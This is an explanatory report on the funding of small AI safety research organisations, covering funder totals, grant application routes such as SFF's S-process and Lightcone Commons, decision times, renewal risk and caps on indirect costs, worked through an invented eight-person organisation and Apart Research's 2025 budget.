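# Funding fragility in small AI safety research organisations: grants, fiscal sponsorship and contracts

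## Who pays for small AI safety research organisations

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, whether from misuse or from behaviour that the developers did not intend. The large AI companies do a good deal of this work. Much of the rest comes from small independent organisations with between a few and a few dozen staff. Assuming roughly $150,000 to $300,000 a year in total costs per employee, such an organisation needs between half a million and ten million dollars a year. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit founded in 2022, has been outgrowing that range. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports the commitments it won from five principal supporters during 2025 and its plan to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year.

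The legal form of a small AI safety research organisation determines who can fund it. Many of the American organisations are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which exempts them from tax and lets donors deduct their gifts. Others are charities in other countries, for-profit companies, or projects with no charitable status of their own. Lightcone Commons, a platform on which several funders choose grants together, accepts charities, companies and individuals, but its *Apply for funding* explains that some of the funders can make only charitable grants.

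Small AI safety research organisations get most of their money from grants, which funders give for a purpose and do not expect back. Some grants go first to a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives and administers money for a project without charitable status, usually for a percentage fee. The sponsor adds no money of its own, but the project depends on it. Organisations also receive money through contracts, under which a customer such as a government body or an AI company pays for defined work, such as testing a model before its release.

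Readers need a few accounting terms to follow what goes wrong. Core operations are the things an organisation must pay for regardless of which projects it runs: management, finance, legal work, rent, recruitment and fundraising. General support is a grant the recipient may spend on anything within its mission, including core operations. The recipient may spend a restricted grant only on a named project or purpose. A reserve is unrestricted money the organisation sets aside for a shortfall. Runway is the number of months the organisation can keep paying its costs from money it holds or has been firmly promised.

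### The funders and their totals

Funding for AI safety has grown very fast. Donors gave around $9 million in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours. The largest funder today is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and mainly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and setting up institutions) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

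The best overview of the other funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Manifund, itself one of the smaller funders, runs a website where anyone can post a project and ask for money.

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz | $409M (232 grants) | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M (Manifund's estimate) |
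| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors, with some funds of its own | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit funder | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund of more than a dozen donors, in the UK and Sweden | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, whom Moskovitz joined in 2026 | $35M (88 grants) | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | Joint grant rounds for many funders, new in 2026 | $0 | $45M |
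| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | about $15M | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M (27 grants) | $20M |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that also makes small grants | close to $0 | $11M |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | German fund, new in September 2026 | no figure | about $10M |
| Manifund | Open platform for project proposals | $6M (144 projects) | $8M |
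| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2M (20 grants) | $4M |

The rows add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the total in 2025 and 54% in 2026. Neither sum is a reliable measure of the field's size, because some errors inflate the sums and others reduce them.

Some dollars are counted twice because, as Manifund warns, several funders pass money to one another. Manifund gives Coefficient's support for BlueDot as an example. Coefficient made BlueDot a three-year general support grant of $25.6 million in 2025, and BlueDot had made about $9 million of small grants by November 2026, so some of the same money may be counted in both funders' rows. Manifund thinks the overlap does not change the overall picture, which seems right because the funders that pass money on are mostly small.

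Unpublished grants are the larger problem. The $409 million for Coefficient is the sum of two lists in its public database, and Manifund found that the database lacks some very large awards, including a $160 million grant announced in July 2026 and another of more than $70 million. The 2025 total on one of the lists also fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks, apparently because Coefficient had re-dated or reclassified grants. The true figure for 2025 is probably higher than the one in the table, but nobody outside Coefficient can tell by how much.

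The 2026 column needs even more caution because it mixes grants with targets and ceilings. SFF's $64 million comes from its published recommendations. Longview's $200 million was a target in hiring materials that it has since taken down, and Macroscopic's $100 million is a ceiling for all its focus areas, of which AI safety is one. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", which covers biological and cyber defence as well as model safety. By November it had not published a list of recipients. Further growth depends partly on AI companies' share prices (TNW, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, 2026; Chen, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, 2026).

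The table omits some funding. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, runs a £27 million programme of alignment research grants with corporate and philanthropic partners, and has announced its first 60 awards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, gave 11 grantees a little over $5 million in total (*Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). The table also omits contract income, because Manifund's bulletin covers only grants and donations.

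### Very large grants and ordinary ones

The $160 million grant went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient is the only funder for now, and it took six weeks to go from first conversation to confirmation. Redwood Research, which works on keeping control of AI systems that may not be trustworthy, received $36.6 million in November 2025, according to TNW, and Coefficient's grantmakers have since recommended more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, received a three-year, $68 million renewal.

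Grants at the other end look like this:

- BlueDot's "rapid grants" average about $3,000, and its grants to people changing careers about $60,000.
- The Transformative AI Fund typically gives $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely goes above $300,000.
- Grantmaking.ai, a new scheme under Manifund's roof, split $1 million among 33 projects in the summer of 2026. There were 581 applications, and the average grant was $30,303.

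Grants of a few hundred thousand dollars fall in between, and are the size that keeps a small team going. SFF's grants averaged about $390,000 in 2025, and those from the Frontier Model Forum's fund averaged a little over $450,000. In autumn 2026, Astralis Foundation's call for proposals, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), offered around $10 million in total, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. It funded only work on the role that countries other than the US and China can play.

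How much of the total a small organisation can even ask for is another matter. Manifund marks six funders in its table as taking general applications: SFF, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, the GTR fund, Manifund itself and the Transformative AI Fund. Together they expect to give $142 million in 2026. That is under 8% of the column, and less than the one grant to Resolution if Resolution meets all its conditions. (Coefficient does run open calls, mainly for training, events and community infrastructure, and has a programme for founders of new organisations. It finds most of its grantees itself.)

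Not all the small funds grew with the field. The Long-Term Future Fund used to give $5 to $6 million a year in 100 to 200 grants. In 2025, while Coefficient was doubling its commitments, the fund made 20 grants worth $1.2 million, and it closed in August 2026. BlueDot now gives away more than the old fund did, but it aims at individuals and brand-new projects, so an eight-person group in its fourth year falls outside its focus.

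Even organisations that the largest funder likes can run short. A commenter on Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruiting post by a managing director at Coefficient, named five organisations that could each absorb another $10 million, and asked how that could be so if money was waiting for people to hand it out. Apollo Research and METR, which both test AI models for dangerous behaviour or abilities, were on the list. Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good organisation might still have a gap:

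- It is trying to diversify its funders, and money from anyone but Coefficient is scarcer.
- It could use more money well, but not well enough to clear Coefficient's bar.
- Its needs grew soon after its last grant, and Coefficient cannot look at every grantee again every few months.
- It is in the queue for renewal and nobody has time to investigate.

Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient had already funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year. So "underfunded" here means having less money than they could use, which is milder than being unable to pay salaries. Still, two of the four reasons concern staff time, and more money does not shorten a queue unless someone also hires grantmakers. 80,000 Hours heard the same complaint from other major funders. Both accounts may overstate the problem, because Muehlhauser was advertising jobs and 80,000 Hours, whose main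 funder is Coefficient, was recommending grantmaking as a career.

If the complaint is roughly true, it hurts small applicants most. Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year. Over some 230 working days, that is about $130,000 a day, so the grantmaker would have a little over two days to handle a $300,000 request, from first email to write-up. Grantmakers do not divide their time this strictly, but the expectation clearly gives them a reason to favour large grants.

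Growth at the largest organisations probably also raises costs for smaller ones. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to budget for higher salaries to compete for talent, and Resolution advertises pay well above nonprofit and academic norms. A small team has to hire from the same pool of researchers with a grant awarded last year.

### An example organisation

The organisation in this example is invented, and its numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy. It has eight staff and no charitable status of its own, so a fiscal sponsor holds its money. It spends $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year.

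| Yearly costs | | Yearly income | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | $900,000 | General support from funder A | $600,000 |
| Core operations | $300,000 | Restricted grant from funder B | $300,000 |
| | | Contract | $300,000 |
| Total | $1,200,000 | Total | $1,200,000 |

It also has a reserve of $300,000. Core operations include the sponsor's 7% fee, which comes to $84,000 a year if the sponsor charges it on all income. That is more than a quarter of the core budget. The $160 million that Coefficient awarded to Resolution would fund this organisation for 133 years.

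The budget balances and does not look fragile in a good year. Funder A covers half of total costs. Funder B's money can be spent only on the project it supports, so money for rent and the bookkeeper must come mostly from A's grant and any surplus from the contract. The reserve covers three months of costs.

Runway depends on the date. Suppose A, B and the customer all sign for twelve months on 1 January. On paper, the organisation then has fifteen months of runway, from a year of promised income and a three-month reserve. If none of them has renewed by 31 December, it has three months left, and the eight people on the payroll can work that out as well as the director.

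## How a grant is applied for, decided and paid

The example organisation has to apply for next year's money well before 31 December, and how far ahead depends on the funder. A grant of a few thousand dollars can arrive within two weeks, but enough money to keep eight people employed usually takes two to eight months from application to payment.

The main routes look like this. Most of the figures come from Manifund's bulletin and the funders' own application pages.

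| Route | Who can use it | Size | Length | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant that begins with the funder | Whoever the funder approaches | $12,000 to $160M at Coefficient | Often two or three years for large grants | No standard; six weeks for Resolution |
| Request for proposals (Open Philanthropy, 2025) | Anyone with a project on the listed topics | $50,000 to $5M | Six months to two years for a project | Two weeks for a first answer, then two months from the full proposal |
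| S-process (SFF) | Charities, sponsored projects, some companies | About $16,000 to $2M in 2025 | New application every round | Five months in 2026 |
| Speculation Grant (SFF) | Same applicants, same form | About $10,000 to $520,000 in 2025 | One-off | From one week, with no upper limit |
| Lightcone Commons | Charities, companies, individuals | No stated range | New rounds, eventually monthly | Two to three months in the first round |
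| Regranting (Manifund) | Whoever a regrantor picks | Mostly $5,000 to $50,000 | One-off | Days |
| BlueDot rapid grant | Anyone doing relevant work | Up to $20,000 | One-off | Five days on average |
| BlueDot seed grant | New projects and organisations | $20,000 to $200,000 | Six to twelve months | About four weeks |

### Grants that begin with the funder

Most large funders choose whom to approach. Macroscopic accepts emails but does not answer most proposals, Astralis takes no unsolicited requests, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has no application form. Julian Hazell, who had done this "active grantmaking" at Coefficient for two and a half years, describes it in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026). The grantmaker looks for a problem that nobody is working on, writes up a project, and searches for a founder or pitches the idea to an existing grantee.

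After that, the steps are much the same whoever made first contact. The grantmaker reads the plan and questions the applicants. Because applicants have an incentive to look good, the grantmaker also talks to former colleagues and neutral experts, as 80,000 Hours explains. The grantmaker may ask for a bigger budget, a different mix of projects or a shorter grant, and then writes a recommendation for someone senior to approve. Finally, the funder does its legal checks and pays.

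Resolution's six weeks suggest that the process can go quickly when the funder wants it to, even for a very large grant. An organisation that no grantmaker is considering has no deadline to meet and nobody to follow up with. Coefficient's programme for founders, Project Tailwind, offers $200,000 to $2 million at the earliest stage, but only to new organisations.

### Requests for proposals

A request for proposals is a funder's public call for applications on topics it has chosen. Coefficient ran a large one for technical AI safety in 2025, when it was still Open Philanthropy, and expected to spend about $40 million in five months across 21 research areas. According to Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), an application went through four stages:

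1. The applicant sent a 300-word expression of interest, and Open Philanthropy aimed to answer within two weeks.
2. If the answer was encouraging, the applicant wrote a full proposal with a research plan, timeline and budget, ideally within six weeks.
3. Open Philanthropy tried to decide within about two months. A short video call was likely to be enough for a small grant, while larger ones needed more discussion.
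4. It paid once it had completed its legal checks.

If the applicant and the funder each use all the time they are allowed, about four months pass before legal work on the grant begins. The call offered general support to existing research nonprofits as well as project funding, with a 10% cap on indirect costs (a project's share of core operating costs).

These times were targets, and funders miss them when staff are busy. Open Philanthropy warned late applicants that it would be slower than normal because its staff had mostly moved on to later stages. It also said it might have to stop taking applications for a separate call on AI governance if it lacked people to read them. It had paused that call by March 2026, partly because it wanted to move staff into active grantmaking, according to Hazell. Schmidt Sciences closed calls on trustworthy AI and interpretability in May 2026 and promised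 decisions in the summer. As of 1 November it had not announced any recipients, although it may have told some privately.

### The S-process and Speculation Grants

SFF uses a method it calls the S-process, short for "simulation process", which lets a funder delegate to several evaluators without requiring them to agree on one list.

1. Applicants fill in one form by a deadline. Nonprofits need charitable status or a charity that hosts or sponsors them, and individuals need a fiscal sponsor. Companies can apply too, with some limits by country.
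2. The same form asks for a Speculation Grant, which is early money. Any application that wins one is sure of a place in the round.
3. The funders agree on between four and twelve evaluators, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Evaluators must at least skim every application that has a place, and they study some closely.
4. For each application they study, evaluators state how much the first dollar would be worth and at what total a further dollar would be worth nothing. The software draws a curve between the two points.
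5. The evaluators read each other's notes, argue in meetings and adjust their curves.
6. The funder draws a similar curve for each evaluator, to express how much money that person should direct.
7. The software hands out the budget in small steps. At each step it picks the evaluator whom the funder values most at that point, and gives the money to that evaluator's best remaining use.
8. The funder makes final adjustments, and SFF publishes the recommendations.

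In this invented case, a funder has $600,000 and trusts two evaluators, Ana and Ben, equally, so they take turns allocating $100,000 at a time. The two applicants are the example organisation and a rival. The table shows the value per dollar that each evaluator sees in an applicant's next $100,000, depending on how much the applicant has already received from anyone.

| Applicant already has | $0 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 | $400,000 |
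|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana on the example organisation | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Ana on the rival | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben on the example organisation | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben on the rival | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Ana goes first and funds the example organisation, because 10 is higher than 6. Ben sees no value in giving it more, so he funds the rival. They continue this way for three turns each, and both applicants end with $300,000.

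If somebody who shares Ben's opinions replaced Ana, the rival would get the first $400,000. The example organisation would get the next $100,000, because 2 is higher than 1, and the rival would get the last $100,000. The example organisation would lose two-thirds of its grant without any change in its work.

At the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a single enthusiastic evaluator can win an applicant a large grant. This is good for unusual research, which a committee might water down or reject. It also makes the grant hard to count on, because SFF changes its evaluators every round and requires past recipients to apply again. SFF divides its evaluators into a Main Track, a Freedom Track (using AI to strengthen freedom and avoid concentrated authority) and a Fairness Track (using AI to empower the disempowered). According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025),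 the three Freedom Track evaluators accounted for $1,002,000 of the $1,014,000 recommended for PIBBSS, a research organisation now known as Principles of Intelligence. SFF slightly reduces individual evaluators' influence by adding a simulated evaluator, whose valuations are the average of everyone else's. In 2026 this simulated evaluator accounted for $10.4 million, about a sixth of the total.

Speculation Grants are for applicants who cannot wait the six to eight months that a full SFF round takes. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025) sets out the rules. About 40 "Speculators" each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 and can approve a grant alone. A decision can come within a week, but SFF sets no deadline for it. Most organisations receive the money within a month of approval.

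A Speculation Grant is an advance on the amount the round later recommends. If the recommendation is larger than the advance, SFF pays the difference. For example, if the example organisation gets $50,000 in May and the round then recommends $300,000, it receives another $250,000. If the round recommends only $30,000, it keeps the $50,000 and receives nothing more.

Speculators have a reason to be careful, because SFF refills their budgets according to how highly the next round's evaluators rate their grants. In SFF's example, a Speculator spends $50,000 from a $200,000 budget, the evaluators like the grant, and the budget rises to $249,000. This rule probably steers early money towards applicants who would have done well in the round anyway.

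In 2025 Speculation Grants supplied $6.7 million of the $34.9 million that SFF expected to pay in connection with the round. Many were between $10,000 and $50,000, and $50,000 covers two weeks of the example organisation's costs. A few were much larger. The Secure AI Project had received $520,000 before the evaluators recommended $383,000, and under SFF's formula it kept the extra $137,000.

### SFF's 2026 round

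SFF closed applications for its 2026 Main Round on 22 April and published the results on 30 September, 161 days later. This met its timetable, which set the announcement for September and payment by the end of the year. Ethan Ashkie, head of Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the process for SFF, wrote that the process had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". Ashkie also wrote that the company had not gone ahead with some applications that evaluators wanted to fund. The company had asked a panel of outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants, and in early messages had wrongly described the panel as able to approve or veto them (Manifund).

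SFF had estimated that it would recommend $14 million to $28 million, but it recommended $63.13 million in 115 grants. Moskovitz's arrival as a second funder explains only part of the gap, since Tallinn's share alone was $34.1 million, more than the top of the estimate. The Freedom Track evaluators directed $31.2 million, though their expected budget was $2 million to $4 million.

SFF can change its recommendations after publishing them. On 3 October it withdrew its recommendation for the researcher John Wentworth, citing public statements it learned of after the announcement. Wentworth had already received a Speculation Grant, but the funders would not pay the rest. SFF also cut the round's total by about $1.4 million in the first half of October, and it warns that details may still change.

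Getting more money than expected still makes planning harder, though it is better than getting less. Suppose the example organisation budgets for $200,000 in May, based on the estimate. It turns down a good candidate in June and lets a researcher's contract end in August. On 30 September it learns that it will get $400,000. By then the candidate has another job, recruitment takes months, and more than a hundred other grantees got their news on the same day. An organisation that decided not to apply because of the estimate is even worse off.

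SFF's funding rounds usually exceed their estimates. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* gives estimates and totals for the rounds from 2019 to 2024. Including 2025 and the 2026 Main Round, ten of the 13 totals were above the estimate (one of them only because SFF counted another programme's grants) and none were below. A director could reasonably expect a round's total to exceed its estimate, but could not infer much from this about any one applicant's share. In 2025, when the whole round far exceeded its estimate, the Fairness Track evaluators recommended $1.8 million, below the expected $2 million to $4 million.

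The example organisation spends $500,000 during the five-month wait and has a reserve of $300,000. If all its income had stopped on 22 April, it would have run out of money in July.

In a milder and more realistic case, only funder A's grant ends on 22 April, while funder B and the contract still bring in $50,000 a month. The reserve has to supply the other $50,000 a month, or $250,000 over five months. By the announcement on 30 September, the organisation has a little under $50,000 left, and the reserve runs out on 22 October. SFF has promised only to pay before the end of December, so the organisation could win a large grant and still miss its November payroll.

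If the money may arrive eight months after the deadline, an organisation that relies on twelve-month grants has to apply for the next one in month four to avoid a gap in funding. At that point it has very little to show for the current grant.

### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons runs a streamlined version of the S-process, and the people behind it helped build SFF's software. The application has four required sections, and applicants can edit it after submitting. The platform can also provide fiscal sponsorship to individuals whose work qualifies as charitable, so they need not find a sponsor first (Lightcone Commons). Evaluators can recommend organisations that never applied, and the platform imports proposals from elsewhere, including those left over when the Long-Term Future Fund closed.

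When two funders like the same project, they split the cost in proportion to what each is giving in that round. If one is giving $10 million and the other $5 million, they pay $200,000 and $100,000 towards a $300,000 project. The rule is meant to stop funders from holding back in the hope that someone else will pay, which Lightcone Commons blames for a lot of underfunding. Funders also pay a 5% fee, of which two percentage points go to the evaluators.

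The first round closed to applicants on 23 August 2026, with recommendations due around 23 October, and by November the platform reported that the grants had been decided. It expected to give out about $45 million, up from its original forecast of $15 million to $25 million, so its applicants also had a misleading figure to plan with. In urgent cases, its "direct grantors" can pay a project immediately and have their budget repaid from the project's allocation in the next round.

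Oliver Habryka, who announced the platform, hopes to reach monthly rounds in early 2027 and to cut the average decision time to two or three weeks. If that works, it would solve much of the waiting problem, because the example organisation spends $50,000 to $70,000 in that time, which its reserve can easily cover. Grant amounts may be no easier to predict, however, because funders commit nothing in advance and can leave at any time.

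### Regranting and rapid grants

Regranting means giving a budget to individuals, each of whom makes grants from it on their own judgement. Manifund gives its regrantors, most of whom work in AI safety, $100,000 or more each. The money can reach the recipient's account less than a week after a regrantor recommends a grant. Thirteen regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025.

The case for regranting rests mainly on early, speculative grants. In August 2023 four regrantors gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged into Resolution. Manifund argues that this grant alone justified everything the programme has spent since. Manifund chose the example while raising money for the next year's regranting, and a list of successes doesn't show how many other grants failed, but $143,000 at the right moment clearly helped start something much larger.

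For regrants, Manifund prefers recipients who have raised less than $1 million. It says that Open Philanthropy and SFF are better suited to funding yearly budgets because they have far more money, although they are slower. The example organisation spends $1.2 million a year, so it could perhaps get a regrant for computing costs or travel, but not for payroll.

BlueDot's application takes about 15 minutes for a rapid grant and about 45 minutes for a seed grant. It had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, nearly all of them in 2026. The German GTR fund may suit a small organisation better, since it has no fixed deadlines, asks for a proposal of one to three pages and aims to give a first response within 21 days. It says it funds work up to multi-year organisation building, but it does not publish grant sizes.

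### Instalments and conditions

A grant's headline figure may include money that the recipient gets only if certain conditions are met. In Resolution's grant, $52 million is conditional, about a third of the total. This is sensible for both sides, because Resolution can plan around the other $108 million and Coefficient does not commit money that Resolution may not need.

Grant conditions are harder on a small organisation. Hazell mentions making the second half of a grant depend on milestones, as an alternative to a plain yes or no. If funder A did this with its $600,000, the example organisation would have $900,000 in firm income and its $300,000 reserve on 1 January, which is twelve months of runway instead of fifteen. A late research result could then cost it $300,000 in the middle of the year. Conditions on hiring can also be circular if the organisation needs the money before it can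 safely make the job offer.

SFF has a different kind of condition, the matching pledge, under which it pays only as other donors give. Applicants choose whether to accept one, and in 2025 those who did got a boost in the S-process. Pledges made up $9.7 million of the $34.3 million recommended that year. For some organisations, the whole recommendation was a pledge apart from an early Speculation Grant. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups, was recommended $1,607,000, made up of a $215,000 Speculation Grant and a $1,392,000 pledge. SFF wants its grantees to have more donors, which should eventually make their funding more secure, but they cannot count pledged money as runway until other donors give.

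### Why funders take so long

The shortage of grantmakers explains much of the delay. Hazell estimates, with low confidence, that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time. At Coefficient, Hazell regularly saw plausibly good enough proposals get rejected or wait too long, mostly for lack of staff, and applicants rejected for that reason get the same answer as those with bad ideas.

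Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker for technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, made the same complaint some years earlier, but added that when Open Philanthropy looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to fund. If that is still true, more grantmakers would shorten the queue but might not find many more good grants to make.

A slow decision can also prevent a project from starting. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI lab and had other job offers. Coefficient funded them in time to start an organisation, and Brewer thinks a slower decision would probably have lost them.

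Still, some of the time is spent on useful checks. If nobody has funded a proposal, other funders may have turned it down for a good reason, which the next funder has to find out. 80,000 Hours gives the example, blended from real cases, of an applicant whose last project collapsed because they screamed at their staff. This would not appear in the application, but a few phone calls might reveal it. Those calls matter as much to the people who would otherwise work for the applicant as they do to the funder.

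Manifund responds by spreading the work among many regrantors. It argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because they know people the professional has never met. This is plausible for a first grant to somebody the regrantor knows well, but less convincing for a $600,000 renewal, where the funder has to judge an organisation's management and finances as well as its ideas.

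### Renewal

Most of this work starts again when the grant ends. Suppose a yearly grant has an 80% chance of renewal each time, which would be a good rate. An organisation that begins a four-year research programme on that grant needs three renewals, so its chance of still having the grant in the final year is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

The 80% is an assumption, and so is treating each decision as independent of the last. Some organisations are more likely than others to have their grants renewed. If half of them have a 95% chance of renewal each year and the other half 65%, the average is still 80%, but 57% of them get through three renewals, including 86% of the safer half and 27% of the other half. A director usually doesn't know which half the organisation is in.

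The example organisation has three payers. If each has an independent 80% chance of renewing in a given year, the chance that all three renew is again 51%. The organisation would therefore have to replace at least a quarter of its income in about half of all years, and the new money may take eight months to arrive.

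## Restricted grants and the cost of core operations

An organisation can replace a lost grant in full and still be unable to pay its managers. Suppose funder A does not renew its $600,000 of general support, and the example organisation quickly wins $600,000 of restricted grants instead. It still has $1.2 million a year. But if the new funders pay no more than 10% on top of a project's direct costs, a common limit, the organisation will be about $143,000 short of what it needs for management, rent and finance. It will have that much more for research than before, but it won't be allowed to use the extra money to fill the gap.

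### What a project really costs

Direct costs are the things a project itself uses, such as researchers' time, computing and travel. An organisation's true indirect cost rate is its spending on core operations divided by its direct costs:

$300,000 ÷ $900,000 = 33%

Core operations are also 25% of the example organisation's total budget. Both percentages are correct, and readers can easily compare one organisation's 25% with another's 33% without noticing that the two are equivalent.

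Funder B allows indirect costs of 10% of direct costs, so its $300,000 splits into $272,727 for the project and $27,273 for core operations. At the true rate of one third, a project of that size needs about $91,000 of core operations. The organisation has to find the other $64,000 elsewhere.

The table shows where it comes from, assuming that the organisation priced its contract to cover the full cost of the work.

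| Payer | Research | Core operations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder A (general support) | $402,000 | $198,000 | $600,000 |
| Funder B (restricted grant) | $273,000 | $27,000 | $300,000 |
| Contract | $225,000 | $75,000 | $300,000 |
| Total | $900,000 | $300,000 | $1,200,000 |

Funder A provides half the income but pays for two-thirds of core operations. If B paid its full share, the organisation could spend another $48,000 of A's money on research of its own choosing. As long as A keeps funding the organisation, B's limit uses up A's money instead of creating a deficit, and neither funder is likely to notice.

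Once A leaves, the organisation has only $157,000 a year for a core budget of $300,000, because $545,000 of the $600,000 in replacement grants goes to research and only $55,000 to core operations. Its reserve could cover the gap for about two years if nothing else went wrong. More grants of the same kind would barely help. The organisation would need $3.3 million of them to cover $300,000 of core costs, and those costs would be unlikely to stay at $300,000 while its research more than tripled.

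A funder could reasonably object that 33% is an average, and that an organisation that already has a director, a lease and a bookkeeper can take on one more project without raising its core costs by a third of the project's budget. This is true of any single project, but if every funder pays only for what its own project adds, none of them pays for the director, the lease or the bookkeeper.

### What funders pay towards core operations

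Funders in AI safety often limit indirect costs to 10%, but they don't all define the limit the same way. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* allows universities and community colleges up to 10% of direct costs. In its example, a $110 grant may include $10 of indirect costs, because $10 is 10% of the remaining $100, but a $100 grant may not, because $10 is about 11% of the remaining $90. The policy gives no limit for independent nonprofits, although the 2025 request for proposals had a 10% cap.

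Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) would permit the second grant, because its 10% limit applies to the whole award. The limit also applies to any project that Schmidt funds through another organisation's call, such as Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* (2026), a joint call for projects of up to $1 million.

Foresight Institute, a San Francisco nonprofit that supports research on AI and other technologies, is stricter. Its *Guidelines and Policies* (2025) limits overheads to 10% of direct research costs and requires them to support the funded activity directly. Rent for the project team's desks would probably qualify, but a director's trip to meet next year's funders probably would not. A $100,000 grant on these terms provides about $9,000 for core operations, enough for 11 days at the example organisation.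 A more recent call, *Local Compute*, has the same 10% limit. Foresight's current programme, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, also offers free office space in San Francisco and Berlin, which could save a very small team a good part of its rent.

British government funders pay more. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* offers to cover all of a project's eligible costs. Applicants can claim 20% of labour costs as overhead without further paperwork, or calculate their own rate and have UK AISI check it. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, 2026) pays overhead of 25% on labour costs and 5% on everything else, and also accepts calculated rates.

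The next table applies each rule to a $300,000 grant to the example organisation. It assumes that labour makes up 80% of direct costs.

| Rule | Left for research | Paid towards core operations | Core operations the project uses | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of direct costs (Foresight; Coefficient for universities) | $273,000 | $27,000 | $91,000 | $64,000 |
| 10% of the whole award (Schmidt Sciences) | $270,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 | $60,000 |
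| 20% of labour costs (UK AISI) | $259,000 | $41,000 | $86,000 | $45,000 |
| 25% of labour, 5% of other costs (ARIA) | $248,000 | $52,000 | $83,000 | $31,000 |
| Full cost | $225,000 | $75,000 | $75,000 | $0 |

A small organisation can't count on getting the better rates. UK AISI has closed the Alignment Project to applications and thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, according to its programme page.

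These percentages also depend on what the funder counts as a direct cost. UK AISI lets applicants include project managers who directly support the research, and Schmidt Sciences accepts "allocated" salaries, meaning a share of the pay of someone who works on several things. Suppose one of the example organisation's managers costs $120,000 and spends a third of the year on funder B's project. If B accepts $40,000 of that salary as a direct cost, its contribution to what used to be the core budget rises from $27,000 to $67,000. The organisation then has $40,000 less for researchers and needs time records that would satisfy an auditor. For a small team, the range of costs a funder accepts as direct is probably the most useful thing to negotiate, and the funder doesn't have to change its official rate.

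Some costs are hard to charge to any project. The Alignment Project's rules exclude contingency money, staff training and the cost of seeking more funding. An organisation therefore can't use its grants to build a reserve or to pay for the months staff spend applying for the money it will need after the project ends.

It may even need a reserve to accept a grant. UK AISI's Challenge Fund, a separate programme, used to pay when a project was complete. UK AISI's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* announced monthly payments in arrears instead, to help smaller organisations with cash flow. That is a big improvement, but the recipient still spends first. If the example organisation spent $50,000 a month on such a project and each payment arrived a month after the claim, it would be $100,000 out of pocket, a third of its reserve, before it received anything.

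### Apart Research in 2025

Apart Research runs weekend research competitions, called hackathons or sprints, and helps the best participants turn their projects into papers. By mid-2025 it had published 22 peer-reviewed papers and attracted more than 3,500 participants, but its existing funding was due to run out in June. Apart Research (2025) asked donors on Manifund for $954,800, enough for twelve months, in an appeal that closed on 30 June.

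| Item | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Eight full-time staff | $691,200 | 72% |
| Team travel and conferences | $102,000 | 11% |
| Research infrastructure, software and fellows' travel | $54,000 | 6% |
| Office rent, subscriptions and other running costs | $60,000 | 6% |
| Fiscal sponsor's fee | $47,600 | 5% |

Apart counted only the last two rows as indirect costs and sponsorship. These equal about 13% of the rest of the budget, so Apart appears nearly able to meet a 10% limit. But the staff budget also covered core operations. If two of the eight people did this work, at average pay, the true indirect cost rate would be about 42%. Apart did not publish a split, so this one is a guess, but it shows how little a donor may learn from a budget's "indirect" line.

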